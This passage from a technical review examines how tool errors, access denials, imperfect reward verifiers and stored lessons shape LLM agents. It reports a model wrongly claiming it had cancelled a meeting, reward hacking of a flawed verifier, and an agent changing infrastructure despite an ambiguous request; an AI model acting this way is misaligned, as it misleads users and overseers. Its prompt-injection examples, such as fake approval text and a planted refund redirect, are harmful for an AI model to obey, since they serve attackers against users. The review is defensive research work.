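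In GRPO, such a zero also distorts the advantages of the other attempts. Suppose three of eight attempts at a task are correct, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.29. If a server crash turns one of the three into a recorded failure, its advantage drops to −0.58, and training makes its correct actions less likely. The advantages of the two remaining successes rise to +1.73, even though those attempts are unchanged.

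Errors in the observations do less harm than errors in the reward, at least when they are infrequent. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a travel-planning experiment in which tool calls failed at random during training and returned a message that the tool was not available. With up to 5% of calls failing, a 3-billion-parameter model later tested without failures did about as well as one trained without them. At 10%, its success rate was clearly lower, probably because too few training attempts succeeded for it to learn from.

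Some developers add such faults deliberately. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which tool failures and incomplete results increase gradually. The model did as well or slightly better on standard tests and much better under noisy conditions. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) also reports gains in both settings. Unlike with an unnoticed outage, a developer who injects a fault knows that it happened and can choose how much the model sees.

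Agents vary from run to run, which makes it hard to tell whether a fault caused a failure. In Kraishan's study, two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A run with a timeout matched a fault-free run 59.6% of the time. Comparing each timeout run with a single fault-free run would have attributed a different end state to the timeout in roughly 40% of trials, when most of that difference was ordinary variation.

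### Error text from untrusted parties

An error's text can be untrustworthy even when its status code is accurate. The text may come from a web page, a software package or another company's tool server, and it may include instructions that serve its writer instead of the user, which is a form of *prompt injection*. These instructions can mislead the agent during the current task, and if the harness saves them as a lesson, they can mislead it again in every later task that retrieves the lesson.

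Auto mode scans tool outputs for signs of injection and adds a warning before the model reads them. Its classifier doesn't receive tool outputs, so hostile text in them cannot reach it directly. But withholding outputs can also hide information needed to judge an action. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while its owner appears in an earlier tool output. Yang and colleagues ran the same checking procedure on several models and found that, with the access rules stated, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations when tool outputs were withheld and 4% when they were included.

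In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026), which tests retry instructions in recovery messages, reports no unauthorised or duplicate effects in 288 runs of Claude Opus 5.5. Both evaluations used attacks prepared in advance. The software developer Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported that an outside researcher had found an attack on auto mode that the researcher said usually worked.

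### What wrong rewards do to training

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of training with imperfect *verifiers*, the programs or models that decide whether an attempt earns its reward. Let $a$ be the chance that a verifier rewards a failed attempt and $b$ the chance that it rejects a successful one. A success then earns $1-b$ on average and a failure earns $a$, so the gap between them is

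$$J = 1 - a - b$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, the gap $J$ is 0.7 instead of 1. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models learning under these two error rates. According to the survey's description of the paper, training is slower when $J$ is between 0 and 1, has no effect when $J$ is zero, and makes the model worse when $J$ is negative.

Random errors in rewards can do little harm. In one study, a Qwen model trained with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. A Llama model, however, collapsed with 30% reversed. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much worse. When a verifier wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python", accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6%.

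By this reasoning, developers should worry more about silent failures than random outages. If a careless query reliably returns a plausible list and the verifier accepts it, the model can learn to send careless queries. It can't learn to exploit an outage that hits attempts at random. However, most of the evidence comes from mathematics and code, and the survey found no training studies of verifiers for long agent tasks.

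Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, tested a correction on agents that operate a desktop by clicking and typing. A vision model looked at the final screenshot and gave a verdict $\tilde r$, 1 for complete and 0 for incomplete. The researchers estimated its error rates on separate labelled tasks, then trained on

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - a}{1 - a - b}$$

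With the error rates above, the corrected reward is +1.29 for a verdict of "complete" and −0.14 for "incomplete". Averaged over the verifier's mistakes, the reward is exactly 1 for real successes and exactly 0 for real failures. The corrected rewards raised success rates by an average of 5.1 percentage points over the raw verdicts. The correction has no effect if applied before GRPO computes its advantages, because that calculation cancels it. It also assumes a single error rate for all successes and a single error rate for all failures. In another study in the survey, a related correction failed on wrong labels that matched the model's own typical mistakes, even when it used the true error rates.

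### The checking procedure

The checks below are ordered roughly from quick and automatic to slow and laborious. They determine what the agent should learn from a signal. While they are under way, the agent must still respect a denial, even one that looks false.

The first step is to confirm the state through a second route. After publishing a release, the agent can fetch the public page instead of relying on the success code. After a filtered search, it can run the search again without the filter, and if the counts match, the server may have ignored the filter. Each check requires an extra call. The search comparison is inconclusive when every item matches the filter, and if both routes read the same outdated cache, they will return the same wrong answer.

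Software can do some of this without extra calls. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) collected rules from clean runs, such as that a price is always positive, and checked later results against them. The monitor flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of sound results. In tests with injected faults, the monitor's warnings, which also listed other tools to try, raised task completion from 10.9% to 28.1%. Detection fell to 46% for kinds of faults that the rules didn't cover. The base-rate problem also applies here. If one result in 100 is faulty, only about 37% of the flags will be right.

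If the state is still unclear and a retry is safe, the next check is to repeat the call. Li and colleagues needed this check because one vendor reported throttling, a temporary limit on requests, with HTTP 400, the code for a bad request. They slowed down and retried every call that returned this code, since a real rejection recurs and throttling usually passes. Retrying takes time and adds load to a server that may already be overloaded. It also misses consistent errors, such as a server ignoring a filter, because the repeated call returns the same wrong result.

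An agent should not repeat a denied call to test the denial, because checkers are inconsistent and a dangerous action could get through. Yang and colleagues got 13, 10 and 16 misses in three rounds of decisions on the same 24 dangerous actions. If a dangerous action had an independent 17% chance of getting through each time, the chance of it getting through at least once in three attempts would be 43%. Developers can instead resubmit the recorded request to the checker with the access rules written out, as that team did, without running the action. Somebody has to write those rules, and an incomplete set could produce new errors.

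The next step is to authenticate the signal's issuer. The harness should identify the issuer from its own internal events, never from the wording of a message. Text on a web page such as "blocked by your administrator" or "the user has approved this" doesn't deny or approve anything. The same confusion can arise between agents. Anthropic points out that when one agent delegates work to another, the instruction reaches the second agent as if it came from the user, so auto mode checks the task when it is delegated. Authentication takes engineering work in every harness and tool server, and it can't catch a genuine issuer's mistake or hostile text that a genuine server passes along.

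Cases that remain doubtful should stay out of the training data and the agent's memory. In the GRPO example, dropping the crashed attempt leaves a group of seven, and training neither rewards nor punishes that attempt's actions. This loses data, usually unevenly. Long tasks time out more often, so excluding every timeout removes many of the hardest tasks. It also means that training doesn't punish an agent for causing a timeout with a command that exhausted the machine's memory. Excluding doubtful cases doesn't remove silent failures, because nobody had a reason to doubt them.

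Finally, people should review a sample of the signals. The testers who approved dangerous commands were answering prompts in the middle of other work, so reviewers should be given few cases, the full record of each, and no pressure to keep a task moving. They will still disagree on fine distinctions. Kraishan's hand labels matched a model's labels in 85.9% of trials on whether an agent had treated a result as a problem, but agreement was much weaker on whether the agent had noticed an anomaly and explained it away.

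A purely random sample would waste most of that effort. In the first worked example, reviewers could read all 483 denials and find the 400 false ones. But the 17 missed dangerous actions are scattered among more than 99,500 that went through, so a random sample of 500 would have only about an 8% chance of including any. Reviewers should therefore sample heavily from deletions, uploads and changes to shared systems, and from the edits that no classifier examined. This finds more of the missed actions for the same work, but only in categories somebody thought to include.

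## Showing the failure to the model during a task

After a tool call fails, most harnesses follow the pattern that ReAct introduced and add the exact call to the model's context, followed by whatever the tool returned. Seeing both the call and the error is meant to lead the model to try something else. In very small models, this record can instead make the same call more likely. Larger models rarely have this problem, but they can misuse the advice in an error message or give up on a call that they should have repeated.

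### How a recorded failure can lead to a repeat

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how much the record of a failure changes a model's probability of writing the same call again. Let $C$ be the context before the call, $a$ the call that fails and $o$ the error that comes back. The *corrective gain* is

$$G = \log \pi(a \mid C) - \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o))$$

where $\pi$ is the model's policy and $\oplus$ means "with this added to the context". If $G$ is positive, the record has made a repeat less likely, as intended. If $G$ is negative, the record has made a repeat more likely.

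The record puts the text of the call into the context, where the model can copy it, and it also tells the model that the call failed. To separate these effects, Gumaan scored the call a third time with a neutral reply $n$, which acknowledged the call without reporting success or failure:

$$\text{copying} = \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, n)) - \log \pi(a \mid C)$$

$$\text{meaning} = \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, o)) - \log \pi(a \mid C \oplus (a, n))$$

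The two terms add up to $-G$. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of writing a certain call, a 4% chance of repeating it after a neutral reply, and a 5% chance of repeating it after an error. The copying term is ln(0.04/0.01) ≈ 1.39 and the meaning term is ln(0.05/0.04) ≈ 0.22, so the gain $G$ is about −1.61. If the model had responded to the content of the error by avoiding the call, the meaning term would have been negative and large enough to outweigh the copying term.

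Gumaan ran the test in two environments. ToolShed is a simulated office with 12 tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages. Each test case was a correct call broken in one of eight ways, for example by leaving out an argument, misspelling the tool's name or writing a date as "September 19, 2026" instead of 2026-09-19. CodeRepair uses short Python problems from the public collection MBPP. A program introduced one small error into a correct solution, such as a flipped comparison, and the Python interpreter supplied the error output. All the models scored the same broken calls, so differences between the models don't come from some making harder mistakes.

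The six models came from the SmolLM2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families and had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Only the three smallest were used in CodeRepair.

The gain was negative for every model in both environments. In ToolShed it averaged −17.38, so the probability of the failed call rose by a factor of about 2.8 per token, or about 35 million for the whole call. The whole-call factor looks large because any exact string of 15 or 20 tokens starts out very improbable.

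Gumaan's second measure, which is easier to interpret, compares the model's probabilities for four calls: the one that failed, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the total probability rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the failure. A model that always picks its most likely next token would have reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases after the failure, compared with none before. Almost all of these repeats came from one family, SmolLM2, whose three models repeated the call in 27% to 43% of cases. Qwen2.5 repeated it in 3%, and the other two models never did.

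Copying accounted for 83% of the effect in ToolShed. The meaning term was small and made the failed call more likely, perhaps because an explanation of the error has to name the tool and the argument again. In CodeRepair, the error output made the models slightly less likely to repeat the faulty program, but copying had a much stronger effect. The correct call also became more likely after a failure because it shares most of its text with the failed call, but its probability rose much less.

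Permission errors had the largest effect of any error type in ToolShed, with gains between −30 and −52. In these cases the broken call wrote to a system file unrelated to the task, so its probability was probably very low at first and could rise further. The larger effect therefore doesn't show that models are especially prone to forbidden actions.

### Four remedies in small models

Gumaan tried an error message that gave only a category name and a long one that included the tool's definition and a hint about the right argument, but neither measurably changed the chance that the model would repeat the failed call. Quoting the failed call inside the error message, as Python's error output does by default, made a repeat somewhat more likely. A second identical failure had a much larger effect, adding 3.33 to the log-probability of the model writing the same call again, so a loop becomes harder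 to leave the longer it runs.

Removing the text of the failed call worked far better. The harness replaced the call with a description generated from its own error type, for instance that attempt 1 at `find_contact` failed because an argument name was not recognised. This removed 76% of the effect. A bare note that attempt 1 had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the text, not from the explanation. However, a bare note gives the model no information for correcting the call.

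Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 ToolShed tasks. The model had up to six steps per task and always chose its most likely next token.

| What the harness did after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Kept both, with a "do not repeat" instruction in the prompt | 58% | 24% | 17% |
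| Replaced the call with a description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Kept both and banned the failed call during decoding | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Used the description and the ban together | 33% | 7% | 4% |
| Deleted the failed attempt and retried | 33% | 80% | 67% |

To enforce the ban, the harness waits until the model has written all but the last token of a call that failed earlier, then sets that token's probability to zero so the model has to finish the call differently. This requires control over decoding, which users of a hosted model often don't have. The ban also blocks only the exact string. In one run, the model kept making the same faulty call with pieces of the error message added as an extra argument.

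The clean retry did worst because deleting the failed attempt restores exactly the context that produced it, and a model that always takes the most likely token will write the same call again. Zhanfu Yang had earlier recommended clearing the context because agents on a benchmark of software bugs made errors about seven times as often when a failed attempt was in the context. The two findings can both be true, since given the same context, a model that samples its tokens at random may write something different. Gumaan concludes that the context has to change after a failure, but not by keeping the failed call in it.

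The "do not repeat" instruction was the only remedy that raised task success, from 10 tasks to 14, although its effect on repetition could be chance. Gumaan offers no firm explanation. The remedies that clearly cut repetition didn't help the model solve more tasks, partly because repetition was not its main problem. In 18% of its actions, the model wrote prose instead of a tool call, for example saying it had cancelled a meeting when it hadn't. The model solved only two fewer tasks with the description, which is weak evidence that descriptions do harm.

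Repeating the call could not fix any of the failures in this study. But after a dropped connection or an overloaded server, the model should repeat the call, and a note telling it not to would be bad advice.

### Explained denials

Several agent hosts send the model a denial in the same form as any other error, so the wording of the message matters a good deal. Two teams tested whether a more detailed explanation helps the agent.

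*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) is an access check in which a model describes each proposed call by five properties, such as whether its arguments fit the user's request, and fixed rules then allow or deny the call. In the paper's example, a user asks for a refund to Bob, but the transaction list contains a planted note with instructions to send the money to Eve. The full denial shows the agent that the arguments don't match the user's request, so the agent can still pay Bob.

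The team reran 70 attack cases on the open-weight model MiniMax-M2.7, using three kinds of denial. The middle two columns count only runs with at least one denial.

| Message after a denial | Tasks completed | Tasks completed despite a denial | Runs with a further denial | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 60.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 0% |
| "Tool call denied" | 52.9% | 32.5% | 70.0% | 0% |
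| No message | 50.0% | 34.9% | 76.7% | 2.9% |

The explanation did best on every measure of usefulness, but the counts are small. The gap between 60.0% and 52.9% is five tasks. The percentages are consistent with 32, 40 and 43 runs that had a denial. The wording can't explain why the first group had fewer such runs, because the agent sees the message only after its first denial. With groups this small, even the difference between 50% and 32.5% could be chance. The 2.9% in the last row is two attacks.

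Sankar and colleagues ran a larger test with LeanGuard, the program that checks tool calls against access rules. In one set-up, the agent learned only that its call had not run. In the other, it also received the rule it had broken and a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange. Each of the five Qwen models attempted 278 customer-service tasks in both set-ups. The explanation reduced the number of blocked calls from 983 to 719. Recoveries, in which the agent met the missing requirement and the call then went through, rose from 34 to 48, or from 5.5% to 9.1% of denied actions (p = 0.02).

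The first column of results below is calculated from the team's counts. Each cell gives the figure for a bare denial first, then the figure for an explained denial.

| Model | Blocked calls per denied action | Recoveries | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1.39 → 1.39 | 5 → 5 | 41.4% → 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.92 → 1.38 | 8 → 13 | 66.9% → 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.63 → 1.48 | 9 → 12 | 79.5% → 82.4% |
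| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.54 → 1.24 | 9 → 8 | 80.9% → 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.81 → 1.26 | 3 → 10 | 75.9% → 71.2% |
| All | 1.59 → 1.37 | 34 → 48 | 68.9% → 70.9% |

The overall rise in solved tasks is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), and the largest model, with 27B parameters, solved fewer tasks with explanations than without. The explanations probably didn't cause that drop. In 35 of the 43 tasks that the model solved only without explanations, its run with explanations had no denials, so it received no explanation. The simulated customers also behave differently from run to run, which can change the result of a task before any denial occurs. On the measures most closely tied to denials, the 27B model improved more than most of the other models.

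Recovery was rare even with an explanation, partly because many denied actions had no permitted version. Of 1,613 policy denials across both set-ups, 153 were for actions the rules prohibited altogether and 191 were for actions the agent had already carried out. In those cases the best response is to stop, but stopping doesn't count as a recovery. A drop in repeated attempts is therefore a better sign that a message works than a rise in recoveries is.

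These results conflict less with Gumaan's than they seem to. Gumaan found that wording barely matters in models below 2 billion parameters, and the one LeanGuard model in that range made exactly as many attempts per denied action with an explanation as without. Explanations reduced attempts only in the models with 2 billion parameters or more. Model size is a plausible reason for the difference, but this isn't established because the two studies also differ in other ways, including their tasks and use of random sampling. Gumaan's successful remedies also either removed the call from the context or stopped the model from writing it again, while both denial experiments varied only the message after the call.

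### What changes in larger models

The copying effect shrinks as models get larger. In the SmolLM2 family, the gain in ToolShed was −23.9 at 135 million parameters, −18.6 at 360 million and −13.9 at 1.7 billion. A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out a single model moves that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan gives the 38 billion estimate mainly to warn against using it. Repeating the measurement on a bigger model would take only a few hundred scoring passes, which is easy for anyone with suitable hardware.

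Evidence from coding agents suggests that exact repeats of a tool call are uncommon in larger models. Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, ran an open-source coding agent on 90 bug-fixing tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3-Coder-Plus and Qwen3.6-27B. A program called ToolPulse monitored the agent and added a message when it detected a problem. It found three identical calls in a row in only 34 of 1,080 runs. In a pilot on 30 tasks without this help, DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeated the call it had just made on three occasions and tried something different after each one, while Qwen3-Coder-Plus never made the same call twice in a row.

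Larger models can still get stuck without repeating themselves exactly. ToolPulse flagged 570 of the 1,080 runs for long stretches of similar steps, such as writing one exploratory script after another. A model acting as judge agreed with about 62% of these flags, which means many were false alarms. Banning exact strings would not affect loops of similar steps.

The team compared four kinds of message. Agents made a real correction after 67.8% of reminders that only named the problem, 59.2% of those that added fixed advice, 52.6% of those that put the same reminder into a structured format, and 56.1% of those that included a suggestion from a second model. Fixed advice did better where the right step was obvious, as when an agent had edited a file without reading it first.

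These percentages don't show how much the reminders helped, because the team didn't measure how often unassisted agents would have corrected themselves at the same points. The pilot suggests that they often would, since the number of successful repairs hardly changed: 101 of 270 without help and between 99 and 105 with the four kinds of message. Reminders can also delay a repair. In one pilot task, the test runner pytest was missing, and the unassisted agent installed it. The agent that received reminders first tried to write alternative code, and installed pytest only after more failures.

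For the most capable models, bad advice in an error message may be a bigger risk than copying. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, with six messages for the same failure. The shortest was "Operation failed." The agents had up to eight tool calls to repair the problem. Messages written for developers hurt the most capable models most, likely because these models follow written instructions closely, including those meant for someone else. The agents had no terminal, so a message telling a developer to run a command or change a setting was no use to them. The study also prepared versions of the messages without any sentence telling the caller what to do next.

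This differs sharply from Gumaan's finding that wording hardly matters. A harness designer who tested error messages only on a tiny model could conclude that their wording doesn't matter and then pass on instructions that mislead a frontier model.

Where the error appears in the context can also matter. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) delivered the same error as a tool message, a note from the harness or a new user turn. When the tool message reported a temporary error and repeating the call was correct, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters did so in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. For Llama models, keeping the failed exchange and adding a user turn prevented a severe problem in which they stopped working. The benefits varied across models and settings.

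If the error is put in a user turn, the agent may treat the text as coming from the user, including any instructions that a tool server or web page has inserted into the error. A recovery rate doesn't measure this risk. A harness that uses this method should write the notice itself, label it as coming from the harness and leave untrusted text in the tool message.

### One failed call written three ways

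In the release example, the agent called `create_release(version=2)` and the server rejected the call because the version must be in the form 2.0.0. The harness could put any of the following into the context.

| Version | Text in the context |
|---|---|
| Call and bare error | `create_release(version=2)`. Error: invalid request. |
| Description only | Attempt 1 at `create_release` failed because the version was badly formatted. It needs three numbers separated by dots. Nothing was created. |
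| Call and full explanation | `create_release(version=2)`. The release server rejected this call because the version must have three parts, such as 2.0.0. Nothing was created. |

The first version is the worst for nearly any model because it gives a small model a string to copy and leaves a large one to guess which part of the request was invalid.

The description suits a very small model because it replaces the faulty call, which the model might otherwise copy. But it can also remove information the model needs. If the harness had left out the required format, the context would show that the model's version was wrong but not what the model had written, and the model might try "2" again or move on to "v2". In any case, the harness should keep the original call in its own log.

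The full explanation is the better default for a larger model. It gives the cause of the failure, what issued the error or denial, and the state afterwards, and it lets the model compare its call with the correct format. It leaves out general advice such as "check your configuration", which the agent might try to follow. This recommendation is a judgment based on separate experiments. The denial tests support explaining the cause, and the OpenAI tests support caution about instructions. A developer can check the recommendation by saving the context just before a few dozen real failures, continuing from each one with each version of the message, and counting how many calls the agent repairs.

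### Choosing a retry limit for faults

When a fault is temporary and repeating the call is safe, the harness can retry it instead of leaving the decision to the model. This avoids models' tendency not to retry, which *Same Error, Different Recovery* found, and keeps repeated failures out of the context. The harness should still log every attempt.

The limit depends on how likely the next retry is to work. Let $q$ be the share of such failures that are temporary, and let $s$ be the chance that a retry succeeds when the fault is temporary. If a lasting fault never clears and retries are independent, then after $n$ failed retries the chance that the next one succeeds is

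$$\frac{q\,s\,(1-s)^n}{q\,(1-s)^n + (1-q)}$$

Suppose 80% of failures are temporary, and each retry of a temporary failure has a 50% chance of working. The first retry then has a 40% chance of working, the second 33%, the third 25%, the fourth 17% and the fifth 10%. The chance falls because each failed retry makes it more likely that the fault is lasting. If a retry is worth making only when it has at least a 20% chance of working, the harness should stop after three. If only 40% of failures are temporary, the first retry has a 20% chance and the second 12.5%, so the harness should stop after one. A developer can estimate the share of temporary failures and the success rate of their retries from the harness's log, separately for each tool.

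A server that is down now will probably still be down a second later, so retries are not independent in practice. The usual solution is to lengthen the wait before each retry, for example to one, two and then four seconds. Ma and colleagues lengthened waits in this way when requests to their model failed in transit. If the server sends a `Retry-After` time, the harness should wait at least that long.

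Rewritten calls need a different limit, because the model can make a small change to a call's text without dealing with the cause of the error. One of ToolPulse's rules compares errors instead of calls, and reacts when the same tool returns the same error again and the agent has changed nothing in the program or its environment in between. For identical calls, Yang, Liu and Sun raised the threshold from two in a row to three after the pilot, because agents often corrected themselves after the second. Three is a sensible starting point for both rules, although no experiment here compared different limits.

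Once a call reaches its retry limit, the harness should tell the model how many attempts failed, over what period and with what error. The agent can then continue with parts of the task that don't depend on the call, or report the fault to the user. The harness should not retry a denied call at all.

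## Keeping lessons from failures between tasks

After a failure, a harness can save a short written lesson and add it to the context of later tasks. This changes the agent's behaviour without changing the model's weights. A lesson that is wrong, too broad or out of date can do more harm than the original failure.

### From a failure to a stored lesson

Suppose an agent using the release service gets two errors on 1 December. At 14:02 a request for the list of releases returns HTTP 503, and three retries also fail because the service is down for an hour. Later the agent tries to delete version 1.9.0 and gets HTTP 403 with the text "maintainers only". After the task, the model writes a lesson about each error, and the harness stores each lesson with the conditions under which it applies.

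| | Temporary fault | Denial |
|---|---|---|
| Event | `GET /releases` returned 503 four times from 14:02 | `DELETE /releases/1.9.0` returned 403, "maintainers only" |
| Lesson | The release list was unavailable. | This account may not remove releases by any route. Ask a maintainer. |
| Applies to | The release list on this service | This account, in this project |
| Expires | After an hour, or at the first successful request | When a maintainer changes the account's rights |
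| Who may change it | The harness or the agent | A maintainer |

The lesson from the denial covers every release because the reason the service gave applies to all of them. If the service had given no reason, the lesson should have covered only version 1.9.0.

The next day, another agent needs the release list. The outage lesson has expired, so the harness leaves it out and the agent requests the list. If a user asks the agent to remove version 1.8.0, the harness retrieves the denial lesson and the agent refers the user to a maintainer.

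The two lessons also have to be revised differently. One successful request shows that the outage is over. An agent shouldn't test the denial by trying to delete something, so a person has to correct that lesson if the denial was false or the agent's permissions have changed.

Suppose the model had stored "The release list tool does not work" with no conditions. If agents use the tool ten times a day at random times, a one-hour outage affects about 0.4 calls on average, so the note prevents less than one failed call. After the outage, it prevents ten working calls a day, and agents guess version numbers or look for them elsewhere instead. The note stays uncorrected because no agent calls the tool and sees it succeed. *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory* (Wu, 2026) describes a similar problem with correct lessons. Once a stored fix prevents an error, the agent stops receiving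 the information that the server attaches to that error.

### When the same task comes back

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, measured how much stored lessons help on 97 banking tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer. They used Spark, their company's shared memory service. The agent could search about 700 policy documents in every condition and attempted each task four times. Its memory started empty.

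In one condition, the agent learned only whether each attempt had succeeded. After a success, it stored a rule of the form "WHEN [situation], THEN [action]". After a failure, it stored an "AVOID" warning that named the failed action without guessing the right one. In the other condition, the agent also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure and wrote a rule from it.

| Model | Lessons available | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks solved at least once |
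|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Its own, from verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Its own, from corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large | Those of Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Its own, from corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Those of Mistral Large | 31.4% | 46 |

With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth. With verdicts alone, it solved 5 on the first and 14 on the fourth. But once it had solved a task, it solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time using lessons from verdicts, compared with 65% using lessons from corrections.

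The lessons helped when the agent repeated a task, but there is no sign that they helped with different tasks. The agent attempted every task once before repeating any, so the later tasks in each round could draw on lessons from dozens of others, but first attempts succeeded about as often as they did without memory. Tablan and colleagues suggest that this is because each task in the benchmark depends on its own decisive rule. The gains from another model's lessons don't show that lessons help with different tasks either, because both models worked on the same 97 tasks.

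Each condition also ran only once, and the feedback was always correct. A company whose customers sometimes report a problem as solved when it isn't would store some wrong rules.

### Learning from errors alone

A correct solution gives an agent far more to learn from than a tool error does. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what agents learn without correct solutions. The agents worked on tasks that the same model had already failed three times, and they could learn only from further failures. They saw the results of their actions, the changes in the environment and any execution errors, but never a score, a correct answer or a checker's explanation. A tool-using agent has about the same information in ordinary work.

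The team compared three ways of storing lessons. ReasoningBank keeps a collection of written memories, SkillOpt revises a single document of instructions, and Evo-Harness maintains general strategies and guidance for particular kinds of task. After each update, the agent retried the failed tasks that had led to that update. The team also tested the lessons on new tasks. The scores below are from tests on websites.

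| Model and method | Test | New tasks, before | New tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, ReasoningBank | Forum | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, ReasoningBank | Forum | 55.6% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ReasoningBank | Shop administration | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | Shopping | 31.1 | 23.8 |
| GLM-5.1, SkillOpt | Shopping | 27.4 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | Shopping | 21.6 | 32.2 |

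The shopping figures are average scores out of 100, and the others are shares of tasks solved. The forum test had only 27 new tasks, so the drop from 25.9% to 7.4% is from seven tasks to two. Across the four sites where the team tested ReasoningBank, retries solved 3.5% to 15.4% of the original failures. Some of those successes may be luck, since an agent can solve a task after several failures without having learned anything. Extending the household tasks to 800 failures did not produce steady gains on new tasks.

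One reason is that the models often misidentify why they failed. Human annotators found a wrong or invented cause in 31% to 53% of Qwen3.5-27B's stored updates and 25% to 39% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, depending on the test and method.

An agent can diagnose an error correctly and still end up with a bad rule. In one shopping task, the agent started a new search from a results page and received "Invalid action!" because it first had to click "Back to Search". It worked this out, but the stored rule was to click "Back to Search" whenever it was on a results page, which would prevent an agent from ever opening a product.

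Another stored rule required agents to transfer a customer to a human after three failed explanations. Two later agents followed it while repairs were still available, and both failed their tasks. One of them had confused the customer by telling them to look for menu items that were really names of internal functions. The team did not rerun these tasks without the rule, so the rule may not have caused the failures.

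When the team removed the wrong lessons and kept only those that people had verified, agents repaired somewhat more of the old failures in all five set-ups, but in four of them the final score on new tasks was no better than with no lessons. Showing the agent the checker's verdict helped a little, as did letting it investigate the failure further, but learning from successful attempts helped much more.

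This suggests storing the error with the call that eventually worked. The error message "Version must look like 2.0.0" is more useful next to the accepted call. If the error came from an outage, the record worth keeping is the request that succeeded an hour later.

### Lessons about what is allowed

Lessons about permission need an extra rule, because a lesson may help an agent complete its task by getting it past a denial. *SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with such a rule. After each task, a second model reads the record and the benchmark's verdict, and may edit a fixed set of files, including one for general lessons and one for lessons about authorisation. Each authorisation lesson has an identifier, a text, links to the evidence, tags and a mark showing whether it is verified.

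The instructions tell this second model to treat denials differently from faults. It may recommend another method after a timeout or a malformed argument, but if a safety check blocked the action, it may not recommend reaching the same result through another tool or route. If later feedback shows that the block was unnecessary, the model may record when the action is acceptable, but not a way around the check.

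In one example, a user reported power cuts in the "northern sector" of a city, but the grid system listed only Sectors 1, 2 and 3. The agent noted that it wasn't clear which sector the user meant, but still sent a repair crew to Sector 1 and restored power there. The lesson stored for later agents is to resolve such an ambiguity or ask before changing critical infrastructure.

The team ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 1,024 tasks, letting the lessons grow after each one, then froze the lessons and ran it on 300 new tasks. The safety tasks test whether an agent avoids harmful actions in general, and the security tasks add an attacker's tool. The table compares two versions of the system, one with its files fixed from the start and one with growing lessons. Both used the same ready-made safety classifier, which the team did not train further for this comparison.

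| Tasks | Unsafe outcomes, fixed → growing | Tasks completed, fixed → growing |
|---|---|---|
| 404 safety tasks, while learning | 33.4% → 29.8% | 67.4% → 69.4% |
| 620 security tasks, while learning | 25.2% → 10.3% | 28.4% → 79.0% |
| 100 new safety tasks | 17% → 23% | 73% → 67% |
| 200 new security tasks | 20% → 0% | 2% → 86.5% |

The lessons worked extremely well against attacks, even in settings new to the agent, probably because attacks resemble one another. A lesson such as ignoring new instructions in a tool's output therefore applies almost everywhere. On the new safety tasks, the agent did slightly worse with the growing lessons than with the fixed files. The difference of six tasks in 100 could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that such lessons carry over to ordinary safety decisions. The authorisation lessons changed together with the prompt, the general lessons and other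 files, so it is unknown how much they contributed to the gains.

### How one permission becomes a standing rule

Agents can apply a user's permission too broadly, just as they can overgeneralize from an error. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 routine coding chores, such as deleting an old TODO file or revoking an unused development token. The first time an agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user told it to stop asking, in one of six phrasings. The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. The 20 chores and six phrasings made 120 combinations for each model.

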